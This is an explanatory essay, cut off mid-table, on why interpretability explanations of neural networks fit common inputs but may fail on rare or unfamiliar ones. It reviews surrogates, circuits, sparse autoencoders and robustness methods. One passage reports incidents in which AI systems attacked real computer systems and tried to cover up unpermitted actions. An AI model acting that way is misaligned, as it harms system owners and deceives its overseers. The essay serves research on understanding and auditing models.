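# Explaining what learned systems do on rare and unfamiliar inputs

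## Rare inputs, unfamiliar inputs and what an explanation covers

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The usual example is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs the network on one example after another and slightly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

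Explanation therefore has to come after training, when interpretability researchers try to work out why the network does what it does. They mostly start from common inputs, since those are the ones they have, and check their explanation on similar inputs. The explanation may be correct for common inputs without covering what the network does on a rare input, or on one unlike anything in its training data.

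The training distribution is the range of inputs that a system met in training, together with the frequency of each kind. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of neural networks, describes the standard assumption as a contract: later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples. Real use often breaks the contract. A medical model moves from one hospital to another, or a vision system meets a new camera and a new climate. Zhao writes the error in use as a sum,

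error in use = error on the training distribution + the price of changing distributions,

and ordinary testing, which sets aside some of the original data and scores the system on it, measures only the first term. The second can be anything unless one knows how the old inputs relate to the new.

### Three kinds of exception

Some inputs are rare but of a familiar kind. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, give the example of a medical condition that appears only once in a dataset on the general population. The patient's record has the usual fields, and the diagnosis is one of those listed. But training lowers the average error over all the examples, and one record among many thousands barely changes that average, so the finished system can do badly on that patient and still score almost as well.

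Other inputs are unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), which means that the training distribution contains almost no inputs of their kind, or none at all. Researchers call the rest in-distribution. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that recognises cars partly by the highway behind them. This shortcut does no harm as long as cars and highways appear together in the photographs, but the program may fail badly when shown a car on a beach.

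Networks that perform equally well on familiar data may have learned different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Every training string could be classified correctly by checking either whether the opening and closing brackets were equal in number or whether they nested properly. All the networks scored at least 99% on strings of this kind. On strings where the numbers match but the nesting fails, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one, some networks classified by count, some by nesting, and a few by neither.

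A model can also produce a rare output on an ordinary input. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program around it usually draws a word at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. If ten thousand customers ask a shop's chatbot, in identical words, how long they have to return a pair of shoes, one of them might be told about a policy that does not exist. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, measures how often a query produces a given behaviour by sampling many outputs and calculating the share that show it. For many of the paper's queries, the share was above zero but below one in a hundred. Even a query that the model refused nearly every time, such as a request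 for help making a dangerous chemical, sometimes produced usable instructions. Those queries were hostile, but the randomness works the same way on harmless questions.

A model can also run without that randomness. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, deals with models that always output the most probable next word. The same input then always gives the same output, so a rare output can only come from a rare input. If such a model fails on one patient and not on others, something about that patient's record must differ, and an explainer should look for that difference. When a model with randomness fails on one run in ten thousand of the same question, the explainer should instead look for why the model gave the bad answer any probability at all, since the question was the same in every run.

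Rare and unfamiliar inputs are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. People who build detectors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs often work with "long-tailed" data, which contain a few common classes (the head) and many scarce ones (the tail). *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains a network both to classify the scarce classes about as well as the common ones and to detect inputs that belong to no known class. These goals conflict because an input from an unknown class can look much like one from a tail class. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) therefore has a separate category for OOD inputs that resemble tail classes. This literature also uses "out-of-distribution" more narrowly than most, for inputs whose correct label is not among the known classes. A scan from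 a new hospital that shows a familiar disease would not count. The wider sense is more useful for judging explanations, since a new scanner can undermine an explanation as much as a new disease can.

Exceptions do not always look unusual. Cen and Raghavan point out that if they did, they would be fairly easy to predict and handle. Suppose a computer science department admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades. It may reject a well-qualified applicant who studied something else and then spent years working in the field, because this applicant has the same subject and grades as many weak ones. A rule may also be too simple for its subject, as when a straight line is used to approximate a curve, and then it is wrong across whole ranges of common inputs.

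### Kinds of explanation, and the inputs they cover

Four kinds of explanation are common in this field. A feature attribution scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to the output. It might show which pixels counted towards the label "car", or which word counted against granting a loan. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the system and studied in its place, such as a short formula that reproduces a network's estimates of house prices.

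The other two kinds concern the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers propose as carrying out a particular computation. One well-known circuit helps language models continue a repeated pattern. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, one part of the circuit finds the earlier A and another copies the B that came after it. Researchers test a proposed circuit with interventions such as ablation, in which they remove or neutralise a component to see how the model's behaviour changes. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a smaller unit. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Each item is a candidate feature, a pattern that may stand for something recognisable,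 such as mentions of a programming language. The list depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did.

Every such explanation holds for some inputs and not necessarily for others. Zhao treats a mechanistic explanation, one in terms of internal causes, as always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. For example, knowing how a model copies a name in one family of sentences does not explain how it recalls a fact.

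Fidelity, the usual measure of an explanation's success, has the same restriction. It is how often the explanation's predictions agree with the system's outputs (or, for numerical outputs, how close they are), averaged over a stated set of inputs, so it may change when the set changes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to estimate Californian house prices on the middle 80% of the income range, then compared it with a linear surrogate on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the network's average output. The surrogate scored about 0.65 within the familiar range but only about 0.29 on the poorest tenth. Some of that drop may come from the measure, which gives a lower score for the same error where the network's outputs vary less, but a reader who knew only the first figure would trust the surrogate too much.

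In the richest tenth, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's own error rose by nearly four fifths, enough that the crude surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. High fidelity means that an explanation matches the system, but it is not evidence that the system still predicts accurately.

An explanation that researchers have built and checked only on the inputs a system normally receives can be called a "steady-state account". Engineers say that a machine is in its steady state once the disturbances of starting up have died away and it is running evenly. A description of the machine in that state can be exact without covering the start or a jam. The label is descriptive, not an established term, and researchers mostly write of in-distribution or distribution-specific explanations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), for example, describe explainers trained on "in-distribution"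 activity in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, and note that there has been little systematic study of how such tools perform on other inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI scientifically, argues that checking an explanation only on the distribution it came from can create an "illusion of understanding".

### "And sometimes it fails"

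Suppose we explain the car-recognising program by saying that it responds to wheels, windows and the outline of the body, and that it is right 98% of the time. This may be true, but it doesn't explain the other 2% of cases, where the program is as much a black box as before anyone studied it. If we add that the program also relies on the road in the background, we can explain some of the failures and predict which photographs will cause trouble. Li and colleagues compare such knowledge to the tolerances that come with a well-understood instrument, which specify the conditions under which it may go wrong. Neural networks rarely come with such specifications.

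The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) explains the limits of an account of how a device normally works. It distinguishes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the design stance predicts what a device will do from what its parts are for, assuming it is in working order. For example, a bell will ring as the typewriter carriage approaches the margin. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the actual state of the particular object, and might predict that nothing will happen when you type in your questions because the computer isn't plugged in. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes the machine is well designed as well as in working order, credits it with goals and information, and works out the most rational move.

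Dennett held that we can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance, except when a device is designed to break down after a certain time, because then the breakdown is part of the design. He was writing mainly about prediction, but the point also applies to explanation. Knowing what a typewriter's bell is for doesn't explain why it stayed silent, so someone has to examine the mechanism.

Neural networks fit this scheme a little awkwardly. When a network misreads a rare scan, nothing in it has broken, since the hardware runs properly and every weight has the value that training gave it. The fault is in the observer's assumption that the network does a certain job. This is closer to Dennett's account of the intentional stance, whose predictions can fail through weaknesses of design as well as through breakdowns. The remedy is still much the same, which is to stop describing the network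 by its supposed purpose and examine its weights and the activity they produce.

Dennett thought a complete physical account of the chess computer was possible in principle but "a pointless and herculean labor" in practice. A complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input is easy to make but nearly as useless to a reader. Dennett also observed that people save the physical stance for breakdowns whose cause is easy to locate, such as a missing plug or a flood. Whether a network's odd behaviour has such an easily located cause has to be checked case by case.

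### Small tests and large-scale use

A reader could reasonably ask whether exceptions are common enough to be worth the trouble. Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each use, and that uses are independent.

| Number of uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically certain |

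If a system fails on one input in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 tests will see no failure 99 times out of 100, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures. These sizes are realistic, since Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed language models at billions a day. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 10,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about three in 10,000, which would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Estimating much smaller probabilities requires special methods.

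Whether a thousand failures in a billion matter depends on how harmful they are and whom they affect. A thousand clumsy sentences do little harm. ARC is concerned with behaviour so harmful that even one occurrence would be unacceptable, so training that only makes it rare is not enough. Failures may also repeatedly affect the same people. Cen and Raghavan describe a hiring program that underrates a particular applicant. Human recruiters also misjudge people, but in different ways, so an applicant rejected by one may appeal to another. If many employers use the same program, it will underrate that applicant at all of them.

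All of these figures assume that the mix of inputs stays the same. ARC notes that a shift between training and use can make an extremely rare event common, and that someone can cause this on purpose by picking inputs that trigger the failure. It can also happen unintentionally. For example, a diagnostic system might fail on every patient with a condition that appears in one in a million of its training records. If a specialist clinic where one in a hundred patients has the condition buys the system, the failure rate rises ten-thousandfold, even though the system hasn't changed. A clinic that sees 200 patients a day can then expect two failures a day.

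## How explanations become tied to typical inputs

Fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when an explanation fails on every input of some kind. To see how much the average can hide, divide the inputs into normal and exceptional ones, and let p be the exceptional share. If an explanation's error is the share of inputs on which it predicts the wrong output, then

error = (1 − p) × error on normal inputs + p × error on exceptional inputs.

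Suppose one input in a thousand is exceptional, and the explanation is wrong about 1% of the normal inputs and all of the exceptional ones. The error is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.011, so the explanation's fidelity is about 98.9%. An explanation that handled the exceptional inputs as well as the normal ones would have a fidelity of 99.0%, and few people would notice the difference. But if the exceptional share rises to 0.3, the error becomes 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.307. Fidelity drops to about 69%, although neither the system nor the explanation has changed.

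The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose we know only that the average error is ε. A group of inputs with share p adds p times its own error to the average, and this can't come to more than ε. The error within the group can therefore be as high as ε/p, or 1 if ε/p is larger than 1, which we can write as min(1, ε/p). For the explanation above, with an average error of 0.011, the limits are:

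| Group's share of all inputs | Highest possible error within the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 1.1% or less | 100% |

The explanation would need an average fidelity of 99.99% to guarantee an error of at most 10% on a group that makes up one input in a thousand. No average guarantees anything about inputs that never occur in the distribution, because they don't contribute to the average. These are worst cases, but an explanation of common inputs often works on some rare ones too, because the system may treat both the same way. We can't tell from the score alone when that happens.

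Averaging also affects which explanation a method produces. People want short explanations, so many methods penalize each extra rule. In the example, a rule that corrected every exceptional case would reduce the average error by only 0.001, while one that corrected a fifth of the mistakes on normal inputs would reduce it by 0.002. If there is room for only one of them, the method will select the second.

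Reporting the error separately for each kind of input avoids the problem if researchers know the kinds in advance. The same method works on training records. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a network's average error can fall smoothly during training while individual skills improve in sudden jumps. The jumps appear only when researchers sort the examples by type.

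### Where the averaging comes in

Surrogates are the simplest case. An algorithm takes a sample of inputs and picks the simple model that disagrees least with the system on average. If one input in a thousand is exceptional, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Feature attributions each concern a single input, but LIME, a popular attribution method, fits a small linear surrogate to data near that input, so it still averages over a neighbourhood.

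Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival explanations. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability methods have likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Stating the uncertainty would warn readers that a small sample may have missed the exceptions, but it would help less after the inputs shift, because researchers would have calculated it from the old ones.

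Circuit explanations begin to narrow when researchers choose the prompts. Researchers often use a single template, such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", and vary only the names and objects. They look for the components that lead the model to continue with "Ann", and score a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's answers on average over the template. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so the inputs are typical only within the experiment.

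Ablation can introduce a second average. Setting a component's activity to zero may disrupt the network in unnatural ways, so researchers often replace that activity with its average over the same prompts. This reveals only what the component does differently from one prompt to the next. Suppose a component signals that the next word should be a person's name. Every prompt in the template calls for a name, so the component is equally active on all of them, and replacing its activity with the average changes nothing. The researchers then leave the component out of the circuit, even though the model might have answered "charity" without its signal. Sharkey and colleagues note the same limitation in a related method. If researchers copy activity from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", they can find what makes the model answer Rome rather than Paris,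 but not what makes it answer with a city in both cases.

Training a sparse autoencoder also minimizes an average error, by adjusting a fixed number of features to reproduce the model's activity over a large body of text. Suppose two concepts produce equally strong activity, but one appears in a hundredth of the text and the other in a millionth. Adding a feature for the rare concept then reduces the average error no more than making the common concept's feature 0.01% more accurate. Training therefore tends to leave the rare concept without a feature, which may be why the autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusal.

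Autoencoders miss some of a model's activity. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers can also predict much of the reconstruction error from the original activity, which suggests that autoencoders miss some things systematically. Longer lists of features help, but a list that gave every example its own feature would explain nothing. Chance may also affect which rare concepts get a feature, since Biderman and colleagues report that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features.

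Newer tools that translate a model's activity into words depend on averages in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe a piece of activity in a short text and another to rebuild the activity from that text. The pair gets a higher score in training when the rebuilt activity matches the original more closely. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though the paper reports that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. An unusual pattern of activity that occurs once in a million passages has very little influence on this training.

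The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Researchers build it by measuring how small changes in the model's internal activity affect what comes later and averaging the results over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy measurements at some positions spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters, measures each separately, and combines the measurements using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. But if some of the discarded activity comes from unusual inputs, the improvement may tie the tool more closely to typical ones.

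The last step is labelling a feature, which researchers often do by looking at the passages on which it is most active. The label can depend on the dataset those passages come from, even though this step involves no averaging. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same pattern of activity very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

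Labels can also hide single exceptions. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for elephants. The word "elephant" should activate both, but training favours using as few features as possible, so the first may learn to respond to every word beginning with "e" except "elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who labelled the first feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly would write "begins with e" and wouldn't find the exception without testing "elephant".

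In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that single neurons are easier to label than the field had assumed. They describe neurons in language models as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Their method groups a neuron's activity into "modes" according to the circuits involved. In one example, it found a rare tornado mode in a Colorado neuron. A label based only on the neuron's usual activity would have missed this mode.

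testingthewaters (2026) asks, in a response titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, which texts these results rest on. One result is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. That figure is an average, so it can't rule out a much larger increase on a few words. If the whole increase fell on one word in a thousand, the loss on those words would rise by 29 times the model's average loss, though there's no evidence that this happens. testingthewaters suggests trying the method on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

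### Wrong about normal inputs too

The explanations discussed so far fail only on exceptions. An explanation can also predict every normal output correctly and still be wrong about the reason for all of them.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two variables, x₁ and x₂, that are perfectly correlated in the data. The system outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, but the explanation says it outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero. The explanation has perfect fidelity on this data, even though the system doesn't use x₁. If the variables become independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative, the explanation will be right only half the time.

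Suppose a bank uses the system to approve loans, where x₁ is the customer's income and x₂ is a score for their neighbourhood. An official who has read the explanation will tell a rejected customer to earn more. This advice is wrong for even the most ordinary customers, as well as for unusual ones. If the explanation had only been incomplete, the official would have had no answer to give and might have been more careful.

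Chris Olah, who helped start the study of circuits, has made a similar argument about explanations of a network's internals. He compares two ways of describing how proteins compete to bind to the same target. One, which he calls a "global story", gives each protein's binding affinity (how strongly it binds) and the rule that a protein with a much higher affinity displaces one with a lower affinity. The other, which he calls an "on distribution story", lists which proteins block which others in practice.

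In an ordinary cell both descriptions may give the same answers, and the list is easier to use. If an experimenter brings together two proteins that don't normally occur together, the list has no entry for them, but the table still gives a prediction. Olah adds that someone who knows the affinities and which proteins occur together can work out the list. They couldn't work out the affinities from the list, because it records only which proteins block which others.

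Olah also gives an example from his own work. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic, looking only at their behaviour on arithmetic expressions. He soon saw interesting patterns and began to form an account of what various components did. When he went back to the full range of training text, his account no longer held. The components he thought he had explained also did other things, which were often their main function. Olah says his understanding of the arithmetic was surely incomplete too, but that he worries far more about having been misled.

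He describes this as a casual investigation and reports no figures, so it is better evidence that the mistake is easy to make than of how often researchers make it. He distinguishes the mistake from misdescribing a component. Suppose someone labels a neuron as responding to golden retrievers, then finds that it responds to floppy, U-shaped ears on several breeds. The label was too narrow, but the neuron does only one thing, whereas the components in the arithmetic case did several things.

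Olah suspects that the cause was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts. Circuits that are inactive on a narrow set of prompts may then become active on a wider one and interfere with the circuit under study. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, disputes part of the evidence for this idea in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. InceptionV1, an older image network, was a standard example of a network with hard-to-interpret neurons, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in its design. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, hidden overlap may be less of a concern. But a narrow study can mislead even without superposition. Someone who studied the Colorado neuron using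 only weather reports might well conclude that it represents tornadoes.

Other researchers have answered Olah, and he himself agrees that people should use the data to some extent. Anyone taking apart an ordinary computer program would want to watch it run, and studying a narrow set of inputs allows fast progress. Normal inputs also help to separate what a network has learned to do from its quirks. For example, a small model that has learned "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" may also make "keep in bay" more likely, because the same components handle all three phrases. A complete description of the mechanism would include "keep in bay", and only a comparison with real text would show that it is a mistake.

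Another researcher replied that the circuit for repeating patterns, which Olah's own group described, also explained only what some components do on a particular kind of text, since they do other things elsewhere. Olah partly disagreed. After looking informally at many random passages, he thought that repeating patterns was at least the main thing those components did, whereas his account of arithmetic had failed the same check.

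The replies also include a more practical defence of narrow studies. When a model behaves strangely on a narrow set of inputs, people will want to know why, and an investigator has to look at those inputs to find out. But the explanation will probably also have to cover how the model behaves on other inputs. For example, to explain why a chatbot gives bad advice to people who write in verse, we would need to know how it responds to verse in general and to requests for advice in prose.

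### Fitting an explanation to the worst case

If averaging is the problem, one remedy is to stop averaging. Lakkaraju and colleagues did this for surrogates in 2020, with a method they named ROPE, for "robust post hoc explanations". An ordinary surrogate is the simple model E with the lowest average disagreement with the system B over the original distribution of inputs. ROPE instead looks for

the E that minimises [the largest, over all shifts δ in a chosen set, of the average disagreement between E and B after the shift].

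Here, a shift δ adds the same change to every input, such as making every patient five years older. The set includes only small shifts that affect few fields, because people reading an explanation usually want to know what happens when a few things change.

Finding the worst shift for a whole distribution is hard, so the method finds the worst change for each input separately and averages the resulting disagreements. This average is at least as large as the disagreement under any single shift, so keeping it low also keeps the worst-case disagreement low. For a linear surrogate, training repeatedly finds the change that increases disagreement most and adjusts the surrogate to reduce it. A set of if–then rules can't be adjusted gradually, so the algorithm instead tries a random sample of shifts and uses the worst.

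This rules out errors like the one with x₁ and x₂. If the outputs are numbers and the stricter disagreement is at most ε, the surrogate is off by at most ε on average both before and after any permitted change to a single field. Its estimate of the change's effect is therefore off by at most 2ε on average. A surrogate that relied on income when the system used only neighbourhood would fail this test as soon as one changed without the other.

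The researchers tested ROPE on records of bail decisions, school performance and diabetes. Each time, they built explanations of a neural network using data from one place and measured fidelity on data from another. These are the results for about 31,000 defendants in two US states. SHAP, like LIME, combines explanations of individual predictions, and MUSE produces one set of rules for the whole system.

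| Explanation | Fidelity in the first state | Fidelity in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ROPE, several linear models | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues emphasise how little fidelity ROPE loses between the states, but the single linear model loses little mostly because it started low. It gave up a good deal of fidelity in the first state, and in the second it was still no better than MUSE and worse than LIME and SHAP. A single simple model can't match the system everywhere, so making it robust to unusual inputs makes it less faithful on normal ones.

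The versions with several models do much better in both states. They divide the defendants into groups and explain each group separately, so the reader has more to take in, though no more than with LIME or SHAP, which used the same number of local models. These results are good evidence that a longer explanation can cover new inputs without losing accuracy on the old ones.

ROPE protects only against the set of shifts that someone has chosen. It doesn't cover a new kind of defendant, with a combination of circumstances that no small change would produce. Another risk, which Sharkey and colleagues warn about, is that altering inputs can take a model outside its training distribution and bring out unusual behaviour. If the altered inputs are impossible, such as a patient whose medical history starts before their birth, a surrogate may be less accurate on real people because it is also fitted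 to the system's behaviour on people who can't exist.

### How far to pursue the exceptions

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the trade-off between a short explanation and one that covers the exceptions makes detailed explanation of large models a mistaken goal. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If such a short description captured what the model does, they argue, we could presumably have built a far smaller model.

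Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, so a short explanation leaves these cases out. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the risks often lie in such cases. They also quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warns that looking for an explanation leads learners to search for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott propose instead studying large patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules.

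The argument is convincing against the hope of explaining a whole model briefly and completely, but weaker against explaining one exception at a time. Someone who wants to know why a program missed a car on a beach can ignore nearly all of the network, and the answer is simply that the program relied on the road. A thousand such answers would be long, but nobody needs to hold them all in mind at once. The large patterns recommended for study have the same problem, because researchers still have to find them using some set of examples and can still be wrong about what happens outside it.

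Even small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers each. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32. They put substantial effort into understanding the next one, which has 432, and failed. All its weights would fit on a page, so the difficulty can't come from having too much data to summarize. Hilton takes this as a reason to work harder on fully explaining slightly complex models, work he thinks the field has done too little of.

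Another worry is that explaining oddities one by one produces explanations that are useful only for their own cases. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this criticism of research on strange effects in training. One of its examples is grokking, in which a network gets its training examples perfectly right but starts to succeed on new ones only much later in training. Another is double descent, in which performance on new examples gets worse and then improves again as networks get larger. Both effects have attracted great interest, but Jeffares and van der Schaar find little sign of them in practical applications.

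To show how easy it is to make up an explanation, they invented one. They took published examples of both effects, rounded the networks' weights and counted the prime numbers among them. In both cases the count rose and fell with performance on new examples. One could invent a story about hidden arithmetic in the training data to explain this, but the correlation, though real, is useless for predicting anything else. They compare such explanations to the ad hoc hypotheses that the philosopher Karl Popper criticised, which people add to a theory to save it from facts that contradict it and which have no testable consequences of their own.

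Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to use oddities to test and improve general theories rather than ignore them. Double descent, for instance, was valuable because it conflicted with the textbook view that beyond a certain point a more complex model does worse. This helped lead researchers to reconsider whether the number of weights is a good measure of complexity. Jeffares and van der Schaar respond to the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanations will be useful by arguing that a rough guess is still better than a random one.

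Their main argument doesn't apply to failures in use, because it depends on the effects having little practical importance. They accept that an effect that causes practical trouble may be worth resolving for its own sake. A diagnostic system that fails on one rare condition causes such trouble, even if explaining the failure would not help us understand networks in general. Their warning about ad hoc explanations still applies. Adding "except for these twelve patients" to an explanation raises its fidelity by correcting it for those twelve, but doesn't improve it for any other patient. To count as an explanation, the addition has to predict which other patients the system will fail on.

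The laboratories have also been moving away from full explanations, for their own reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail.

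One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. Another is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up having done things they weren't allowed to do. People investigating such incidents need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which circumstances influenced it.

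With this change, Anthropic's team spends more of its effort on exceptions and studies them as they turn up, instead of waiting for a full theory that would cover them. But researchers built some of the tools for this work by averaging over ordinary text, and an incident is by definition not ordinary. A fluent description of a model's activity during an incident could be wrong without looking wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions in a safety audit of the model Claude Opus 4.6, they checked the findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed too.

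## Testing explanations on inputs they were not built from

Researchers can test whether an explanation covers unfamiliar inputs by using it to predict what the system will do on them, then running the system and comparing the results. Li and colleagues point out that researchers rarely do this. In most tests, they instead predict what will happen when someone interferes with the network's components. The tests on new kinds of input mostly use small networks or narrow tasks, where the experimenter can tell which inputs are unfamiliar and what the right answers are.

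### Simplified networks that generalise too little or too well

Researchers often simplify part of a network before explaining it, because the simplified version is easier to plot and describe. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on new inputs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. Each network had to predict the type of the next closing bracket, so it needed to find the most recent bracket still open.

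A transformer finds earlier items through attention. At each position, a component called an attention head gives every earlier position a weight and takes in information mainly from those with the largest weights. It calculates each weight by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for the earlier position (the key).

Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head in three ways:

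- Dimensionality reduction kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most over 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering sorted the keys and queries from those strings into groups, and replaced each with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention left the keys and queries alone but gave all the weight to the highest-scoring position. This method doesn't depend on a sample of inputs.

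With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of strings whose bracket arrangement had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Someone who had studied only the simplified network would have expected the original to fail on these strings.

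One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new arrangements, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. At these depths, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most weight but still got the answer wrong because it gave other brackets too much. Saying that the network attends to the most recent open bracket is therefore a good description at familiar depths, but it omits the stray attention that causes some of the failures at greater ones. The match on new arrangements did not extend to deeper nesting, so a single successful test doesn't show that an explanation will hold for every kind of new input.

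Friedman and colleagues suggest that the other two methods generalised too little because they keep whatever varies most, which seems to include whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is often enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones need finer distinctions, which the network represents more weakly. An eight-dimensional version made much the same mistakes as the original at familiar depths but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Adding unfamiliar strings to the sample might help, though the methods could still discard an important feature that varies little.

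The researchers found a similar but less consistent gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest on precise tasks, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that copied earlier names reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. But the researchers found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the correct bracket.

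Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty. For a long time they studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so no experiment with bars and grids could have revealed what these neurons do.

### Circuits and attributions after a change of input

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits still work when the prompts change. They used four standard tasks: working out which of two people receives a gift, adding numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and remembering which object is in which box. For each task, they wrote several versions that differed in wording, complexity or subject. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others, in up to three language models. A circuit scored 1 if it reproduced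 the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 if it did no better than a baseline with the whole circuit disabled.

They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than chance variation could explain. These are the results for 136 pairs of versions:

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
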